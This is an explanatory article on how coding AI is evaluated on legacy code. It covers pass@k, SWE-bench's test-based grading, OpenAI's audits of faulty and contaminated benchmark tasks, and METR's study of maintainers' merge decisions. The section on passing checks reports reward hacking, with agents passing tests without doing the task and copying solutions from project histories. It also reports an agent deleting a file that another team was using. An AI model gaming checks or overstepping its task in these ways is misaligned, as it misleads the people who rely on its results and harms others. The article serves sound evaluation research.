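# Measuring Coding AI on Legacy Code: Unit Tests, LLM Judges and Acceptance Rates

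## What pass@k measures and what maintaining old code requires

Coding models are language models that write and edit computer programs. Some complete a line while a developer types. Others work as coding agents, which read a codebase, edit files and run commands until they finish a task. Researchers and companies compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 benchmarks, covering work from drafting requirements to testing and maintenance.

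The best-known coding benchmarks score a program by running it on inputs with known answers. This suits small, new, standalone programs, but much software work consists of changing programs that people already rely on. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. A developer changing an old system has to get the new behaviour right and leave the rest alone. Colleagues have to approve the change, and the next developer has to be able to build on it. A model's ability to do this can be evaluated by running tests, having a language model judge the code, or recording what developers accept and keep.

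### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks that the result is the expected one. For example, a test for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list might call it on the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and check that it returns 12 (programmers count positions from zero, so the 5 and the 7 are in even positions). Passing this test shows that the function is right for that list, but gives no direct information about untested lists.

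The example comes from HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. At the time, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, and they found that wrong programs from their own model often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They added that developers use tests to judge code. So they wrote 164 small problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand to avoid exercises whose solutions were already in the public code that the model had trained on.

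A language model can give a different answer every time someone runs it, so a score has to fix how many tries count. The score that Chen and colleagues used, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests of a task. One could measure it by drawing k solutions and looking whether any passes, but a single draw of that kind gives a noisy number. They drew a larger number n of solutions instead (200 in their paper, for k up to 100), counted the c solutions that passed, and computed

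pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k solutions, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance of picking only failures, so one minus the ratio is the chance of picking at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

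Suppose a model produces ten solutions to a task and three of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Using 0.30 as the chance of success per try gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. In effect, it lets the same failed solution appear twice in one group.

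So the same ten solutions score 0.30 or 0.92, depending on k. A user benefits from the higher figure only if something can pick out the passing solution. Someone with five candidates and no tests or other way to tell them apart can only choose at random, and will be right 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. A version of Codex they tuned further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, at least one passed for 77.5% of problems. When they chose one of the 100 without tests, by taking the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, they solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain was lost. They had in mind an autocomplete tool, where the user sees one suggestion and there are no tests to run.

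The choice of k also affects how developers set a model's temperature, which controls how varied its output is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied guesses raise the odds that at least one is right. Tuning for pass@100 makes output more varied, which is of little use to a developer who will read only one suggestion.

### From single functions to whole repositories

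HumanEval problems are self-contained and can be solved in a few lines of code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied test-based scoring to real projects from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users there file issues to report bugs or request features. Contributors respond with pull requests, which submit patches (proposed changes to the code) for the project's maintainers to review. The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every case that failed to install or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

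On each task the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, on average some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch. The human patches changed 33 lines on average, so finding the right place is a good part of the job. The grading software restores the old code, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Two lists of tests decide the result:

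- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check for regressions, changes that break behaviour that worked before.

Every test on both lists has to pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that fixing half the bug therefore earns the same score as fixing the bug and breaking something else, or as producing no valid patch.

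The headline figure is the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which an agent's single patch passes all the tests. This is a form of pass@1. With one sample, n and k are both 1, so the pass@k formula returns 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it does not. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some agent set-ups generate several patches internally and submit the one that looks best. The score then also depends on how well the set-up chooses.

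In the original paper, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that grades in the same way. Some of the tests behind such scores are faulty, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* documents this problem in a widely used subset of the original tasks.

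Even sound tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. In one SWE-bench task, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted a section wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function but wrote it as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the patch scored zero. Without that test, the patch could have counted as a success, and users who had left the setting off would have encountered the error.

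The pass-to-pass list is useful here, with a median of 51 tests for existing behaviour per task. But the grader runs only the tests in files that the human pull request edited, so it can miss a patch that breaks something tested elsewhere in the project. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran projects' whole test suites on patches from models and found regressions of this kind. Wang and colleagues also judged that even the full suites would miss some bugs.

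Jimenez and colleagues warned that testing by execution alone is insufficient, because generated code can be less comprehensive, efficient or readable than what people write. When they read a small set of patches closely, they found that the models focused on the immediate problem and paid little attention to the project's style or to existing code elsewhere in it. Many of the human patches improved the structure of the code and prevented later problems, a difference the resolve rate does not measure.

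### Legacy code and maintainability

Legacy code is old code still in use, often with few tests, missing documentation and behaviour that other systems depend on. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, the programmer Michael Feathers (2002) first defines it neutrally as code from the past that people maintain because it works. He then argues that its distinguishing feature is a lack of tests rather than its age, because without tests nobody knows whether a change has made things better or worse. His later book of the same title says that "legacy code is simply code without tests", a definition that Ayende's *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code* quotes and disputes.

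The disagreement is reasonable, since tests do not recover missing documentation or the reasons behind an odd design. SICPers' *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* proposes a milder wording, code with insufficient tests, and asks whether a programmer can be confident of discovering the consequences of a change. That wording fits more of the old systems that companies run, because these systems often have some tests, but not for everything that matters.

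Feathers advises programmers to write tests that record what such code does now before they change it. For this purpose, the code's current behaviour counts as correct, because users of a running system have usually come to depend on it. If the tests reveal a result that looks wrong, the programmer should deal with it separately.

SWE-bench draws on code that is easier to maintain than much of the world's software. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because they tend to have better test coverage, and kept only pull requests that changed test files. Some of the code is old. Brand and Denain note that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human experts checked, date from 2020 or earlier. But even the old code has tests and active maintainers. Most of the tasks are also small. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than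 15 minutes for 39% of the Verified tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. A high resolve rate is therefore good evidence that a model can make contained bug fixes in well-tested Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can maintain a payroll system that only three people understand.

Maintainability is how easily people can change code later without introducing defects or lowering its quality. The definition draws on ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality. In the 2023 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted, a product is maintainable if the people who are meant to look after it can change it successfully and without wasted effort. The standard divides it into five parts:

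- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others;
- reusability: the same code can serve in more than one system;
- analysability: maintainers can work out what a change would affect, or where a fault lies;
- modifiability: maintainers can change the code without introducing defects or degrading its quality;
- testability: maintainers can design and run a meaningful test for a requirement.

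ISO/IEC (2023) places functional correctness, which means giving accurate results, within functional suitability. Functional suitability and maintainability are two of the standard's nine top-level characteristics, so a product can do well on one and badly on the other. Unit tests mainly measure correctness and give only indirect evidence of maintainability, for instance when a later change to the same code goes wrong.

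### Two patches that pass every test

Suppose a company has an old routine that calculates its invoices. It works out the 7.5% sales tax on each line, rounds that amount down to a whole cent, and then adds up the results. Three items at $9.99 each carry $0.74925 in tax, which becomes $0.74, so the invoice shows $2.22 in tax. Most programmers would calculate the tax on the total and round once, which gives $2.25. Nobody remembers why the routine rounds each line. No test covers the rule, because the tests all use round prices such as $100, where both methods give $7.50. But a monthly report uses the same routine to recalculate the tax on every invoice, and compares the result with what customers paid.

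The company now wants a 10% discount for charities. A new test checks that a $100 item costs a charity $96.75, which is $90 plus $6.75 in tax. One of two submitted patches adds a few lines to the routine and leaves the rounding unchanged. The other copies the routine, adds the discount to the copy, "corrects" the rounding there, and sends all invoices through the copy. The old version stays because the report still calls it.

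Both patches pass the new test and all the old ones. Both therefore resolve the task in SWE-bench's terms, and each would add one to c in the pass@k formula. But if the company merged the second patch, the report would no longer match the invoices at the end of the month. With 10,000 invoices like the one above, the difference would be $300, and someone would have to find the cause. The company may well want to change its rounding rule one day, but by Feathers's reasoning it should decide that separately, with the people who use the report, rather than in a patch about charity discounts.

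A patch that passes the tests is also good maintenance only if several conditions hold. The table lists these conditions as steps and applies them to the two patches.

| Step | Small patch | Copied routine |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the behaviour that matters | No, nothing tests the rounding | No, nothing tests the rounding |
| Nothing untested breaks | Holds | Fails: the monthly report no longer matches |
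| A reviewer would merge the change | Probably | Doubtful, unless the reviewer takes the new rounding for an improvement |
| Later changes stay easy | Yes, there is one routine to edit | No, a new tax rate means editing two routines |

Test coverage is a property of the test suite, so both patches get the same answer on it. Untested breakage needs its own step because tests for legacy code rarely cover everything that matters, and a patch can break something important without failing a test. The small patch keeps the report working because its author was careful or lucky, and its test score would be the same if the report had broken.

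Deciding whether to merge a change takes judgement about the particular project. The evaluation group METR has asked project maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass the tests. The problems caused by a hard-to-change codebase appear later, after that review. Chen and colleagues point out in *SWE-CI* that a brittle fix and a clean, extensible one can pass the same tests, and that the difference becomes visible only when the code has to change again.

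### LLM judges and acceptance rates

An LLM judge, which some companies call an autorater, is a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. For code, the judge typically receives the task and the proposed change, and returns a score or a verdict. It can assess things that no test executes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that scores based on running code depend heavily on the quality of the tests and apply only to code that runs. It presents LLM judges as one way around these limits, though little explored at the time. In the invoice example, a judge might mark down the copied routine, which would help predict whether a reviewer would merge the change and whether later changes would stay easy. It could also warn of untested breakage, but only if it has the monthly report's code and traces the connection to the change. A judge that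 receives only the patch might even score the copy higher, since its rounding looks more correct. Because a judge's verdicts are predictions, its developers need to calibrate it. They adjust it until its verdicts agree with trusted labels, such as the decisions of human reviewers, and then check the agreement on cases it has not seen.

The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept, although products differ in what they count as shown and as accepted. For pull requests, the matching figure is the merge rate. Both are calculated from telemetry or project records of live use, which researchers call online evaluation, as opposed to offline evaluation on stored tasks. An acceptance rate avoids the oracle problem of pass@k because it concerns the one suggestion that the developer saw. The merge rate bears directly on the reviewer step, since it counts real decisions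 by people who know the project. It is a weak measure of breakage that tests don't catch, because a developer who approves the "corrected" rounding on the third of the month doesn't learn about its effect on the report until the thirty-first. Retention, the amount of accepted code that remains after a stated time or at a stated point such as the next commit, can reflect some of these late discoveries if the period is long enough. It is also the closest that usage data comes to measuring whether later changes stay easy, but it is ambiguous, because code can survive for years either because it is good or because nobody dares to change it.

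## OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The invoice example assumed that the tests were right about the behaviour they checked. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the benchmarks that AI companies quote most often, the tests are frequently wrong, so a test result can be wrong even about correctness. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and withdrew its support from each.

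### The hard problems in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

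OpenAI's researchers selected the 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, serious enough to make a problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for functions missing from the problem description. The other 5.1% had other kinds of faults.

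The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they were hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The 362 problems outside the audit probably contain fewer tests that reject good patches, since o3 passed them reliably. But they could contain any number of tests that are too lenient. If a half-finished patch is enough to pass, o3 passes every time and the problem is never reviewed. The February audit therefore mainly provides evidence about tests that are too strict.

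### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

Some models also passed problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This is a sign of contamination, which is when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or their solutions.

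To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the description, the human patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model graded how much new detail each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff then read the conversations.

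All three models could reproduce the human patch or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after seeing the problem's identifier and a fragment of a sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the patch from an identifier alone.

OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the description left out. For example, a model that remembered a function's real name would pass a test that an engineer new to the project would fail by choosing a different sensible name. OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so it is unclear how much of any score comes from memory.

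OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In its tests for contamination, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases with SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete human patch.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and by then the best score on them had reached 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

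- In the agent-assisted review, coding agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them to separate real gaps in a description from gaps that a competent programmer could fill. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- In the human review, five engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the human patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

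OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so both counts could be too low. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published no labels for individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders cannot check the counts or recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

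OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. The examples below come from its earlier audit and from *swe bench pro is even worse*, a review of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks that appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark.

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the description does not specify. One Verified task asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the human patch but not in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails with an import error.
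- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. In a Verified task from the mathematics library SymPy, the human pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature. A task from the forum software NodeBB says that people with an invitation should be able to register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address.
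- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the original developers had made "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of". The tests preserve the mistake. They expect the answer "false" to the question whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

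OpenAI traces such faults to how these benchmarks are made. People wrote the issues and pull requests for colleagues, often during a long discussion, and wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. They were not trying to define what every acceptable solution must do.

### Which faults raise scores

Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and most misleading prompts cause good patches to fail, which makes models look worse than they are. Of the four faults, only low-coverage tests inflate scores, because they let incomplete patches pass.

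Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that an agent could neither read in the description nor infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Yet the ranking of the agents held up when Ding removed the affected tests. Strict tests may therefore distort estimates of what agents can do more than they distort comparisons between agents.

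Low coverage was also the fault on which OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed most. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agent pipeline in 4.1%, or about 30. Both figures may be too low because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which made overly strict tests easier to find than lenient ones. The review of 100 random tasks had no such filter, and its author reported that in many cases the tests barely checked the required function. However, that author relied on Claude for much of the analysis, and OpenAI's engineers looked at each task more carefully.

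The top score of 80.3% is a reason for suspicion. It means about 587 passes, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 tasks that were not found to be broken, so the model must have passed at least about 105 broken ones. Low test coverage was the main fault in at most 69 of those. In the other 36 or more, the main fault should have made passing harder. The model may have used nearby code to guess what the tests required, or remembered the solutions from training. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

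### Re-scoring agents with stronger tests

Researchers had begun to look for lenient tests before OpenAI's audits. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran the new tests on the human patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human patch, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

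One task concerns a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library. The function should handle missing values in its x and y data, but the original test only covers points where both values are missing. An IBM agent passed this test with a patch that raises an error when only x is missing.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, 92 of which were wrong. The researchers also repaired the software that reads the test results, which had been misreading many test names. This repair exposed another 79 wrong patches. After both corrections, the leading agent fell from 55% to 53.6%, tying with the agent that had been second, and 11 of 45 agents changed rank. The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed.

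Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found a much larger problem. They had language models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

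Some of those rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, but a new test uses other types of value, such as numbers, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert them to text. According to the paper's summary, the issue does not mention passwords that are not text, so the new test could count as overly strict by OpenAI's definition. The researchers tried to prevent this by loosening tests that rejected correct alternative solutions, but they relied on language models to identify those solutions. The drop to 62.2% may therefore overstate the effect of lenient tests.

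Loosening strict tests carries the opposite risk, that wrong patches may pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a loosened pylint test that accepts any absolute file path containing the name "pylint", including wrong ones. The paper treats the score gains from loosening as upper bounds, since a patch may be wrong in the part the test no longer checks.

### Passing a check without doing the task

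Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task it is meant to verify, which researchers call reward hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a few such passes when it searched its records of older models on SWE-bench Verified. Agents can also look up the answer during a test, which is different from having seen it in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from projects' change histories.

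How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

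These rates don't show how many SWE-bench passes are false, because the scenarios differ and the instructions affect the rates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before the agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

### How far better tests can go

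Better tests can fix much of this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and released a corrected set of 642. An automated audit flagged faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on them. The team checked each repair by having the task solved again blind, and made the graders harder to cheat. In the invoice example, a similar review might have added a test with $9.99 prices, which would have caught the changed rounding.

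Such work improves test coverage and reduces unnoticed breakage but does not eliminate it. *SWE-ABS*, for instance, looks for untested code only within the function or class that a patch changes, so it would miss untested code in the monthly report, which is elsewhere in the system.

Better tests also don't check whether a reviewer would merge the patch or whether the code would stay easy to change. If the copied routine went back to the old rounding, both patches would produce the same invoices and pass the same tests, however thorough. A reviewer might still reject the copy, and the next change in the tax rate would still require editing two routines.

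## METR's review of test-passing patches by project maintainers

SWE-bench's tasks come from real projects, so an evaluator can ask those projects' maintainers whether they would merge an agent's patch. METR did this in a study published in March 2026 and concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and models' test scores on those 95 are close to their scores on the full set.

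The AI patches came from runs by the research group Epoch AI with five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same issues that the projects had already merged.

The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer could remember an old fix. They received the patches in rounds, with at most one patch per issue in each. The researchers checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same issue again, and found no sign of either.

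Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were before the fix. The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

The researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, they had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the researchers did not pick the 31 patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many of the harder tasks. The study may therefore miss some failing patches that maintainers would have merged.

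### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (about 68%), even though the projects had once merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably not bad. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher, so reviewers considered at least half of the rejected patches nearly finished. Reviewers differ over the remaining details, and a project's standards can also change over the years.

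This noise affects how one should read the AI results. If maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects merged, a model that wrote equally good patches would score 68%, and someone might conclude that it fails a third of the time. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. Test scores don't require this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

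The adjustment is exact if reviewers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging, regardless of who wrote them, and none of the others. For example, if half of a model's patches deserve merging, reviewers would accept 34% of its patches, and dividing by 0.68 gives the correct 50%. If reviewers also accept some bad patches, the adjusted rate is too high.

The 68% baseline may also be slightly wrong for this comparison. The human patches were a random half of those available, so they covered both easy and hard issues. The AI patches under review had passed the tests, so they probably came more often from easy issues. If reviewers accept patches for easy issues more readily, the baseline should be higher, and the adjustment makes the models look too good. If reviewers recognized old human patches, however, that would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

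The same noise limits any LLM judge that a company trains on maintainers' merge decisions, because another maintainer might have decided differently.

### The size of the gap

On average, adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores. The standard error, or typical size of the random error in the estimate, was 2.7 points. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate, which here means between about 19 and 30 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

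These two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If t is the average test score and m the average merge rate before adjustment, then

t − m = 34.9

t − m / 0.68 = 24.2

and the solution is t ≈ 57.6 and m ≈ 22.7. So the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. Of the patches that passed, maintainers rejected about 61%. The adjustment lowers that share to about 42%, which is the figure that METR rounds to "roughly half".

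The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which rests on only 47 reviews. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 29 at 80%, so test scores overstate the merge rate across the whole range.

The gap also varied between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the high figure could reflect a demanding project or a strict reviewer.

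To check whether maintainers were simply being too picky, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. AI scores were still only about half as high as the test scores.

The difference looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the researchers had to extrapolate.

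### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality**: the patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code**: the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality**: the patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Better tests, like those in *SWE-ABS*, could catch many problems of the first two kinds, but not poor code quality. In the invoice example, a maintainer who knew about the monthly report would reject the copied routine for breaking other code, and one who didn't know might still reject it as duplicate code.

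The reasons for rejection varied from model to model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of patches that maintainers accepted rose considerably, but so did the share that passed the tests despite faults in core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4's patches had problems only with code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

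A yes-or-no merge decision does not show Opus 4's progress. A patch that needs tidying saves a maintainer more work than one that does nothing useful, but both count as rejections.

Test scores can miss differences in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the study, Claude Opus 4 had 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality. That difference would matter to a company choosing a model for a codebase it expects to maintain for years.

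### Whether merge rates are improving more slowly

The researchers also fitted a straight line to the scores by each model's release date. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If this held up, the benchmark would be overstating progress as well as the current level. The evidence for it is weak, as the researchers say themselves, because the result depends heavily on which models and projects they include:

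| Data | Test score minus merge rate, in points (standard error) | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All patches, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All patches, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
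| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap between test scores and merge rates is large in every row. The difference in yearly progress is less than two standard errors from zero in the main analysis. It almost disappears when the researchers include only models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5. For scikit-learn, the difference has the opposite sign. Because reviewers accept only 68% of good patches, any rise in the unadjusted merge rate looks about a third smaller than it is, so the unadjusted difference of 15.5 is less firm than it looks beside the adjusted one.

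Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, the slower growth in merge rates is about what one would expect if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same or improved a little. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had always merged the same share of passing patches, 58% after adjustment, a 28-point rise in test scores would have raised the merge rate by about 16 points, slightly less than the actual rise.

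Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single jump in late 2024 and no change. Its author left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the others and used it to predict the missing merge rate. The steady rise had a Brier score (a form of squared error, so lower is better) of 0.0129, the single jump 0.0117 and no change 0.0100.

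These scores correspond to typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points. With five models, differences that small are poor evidence for any of the three descriptions. The method also puts the steady rise at a disadvantage, because when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is left out, the line is fitted to four models released between February and September 2025 and has to be extended back eight months.

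The winning description also leaves out the jump that the blogger saw in the chart and that METR describes as a large increase. A test that misses a jump of that size can hardly rule out slower progress after it. The choice of models adds noise, since Anthropic sells Opus as a larger model than Sonnet and GPT-5 comes from another company. The merge data are therefore too sparse to show either that progress was slower by this standard or that it had stopped.

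### One attempt, without feedback

METR's study estimates how often an agent's first submission is ready to merge, which is a stricter standard than whether the agent could produce a mergeable patch with feedback. Each agent had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and the human patches in the baseline were the final, merged versions. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. A single comment might be enough to fix a badly named function or a departure from the project's style. The researchers suggest a future study comparing how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished patch.

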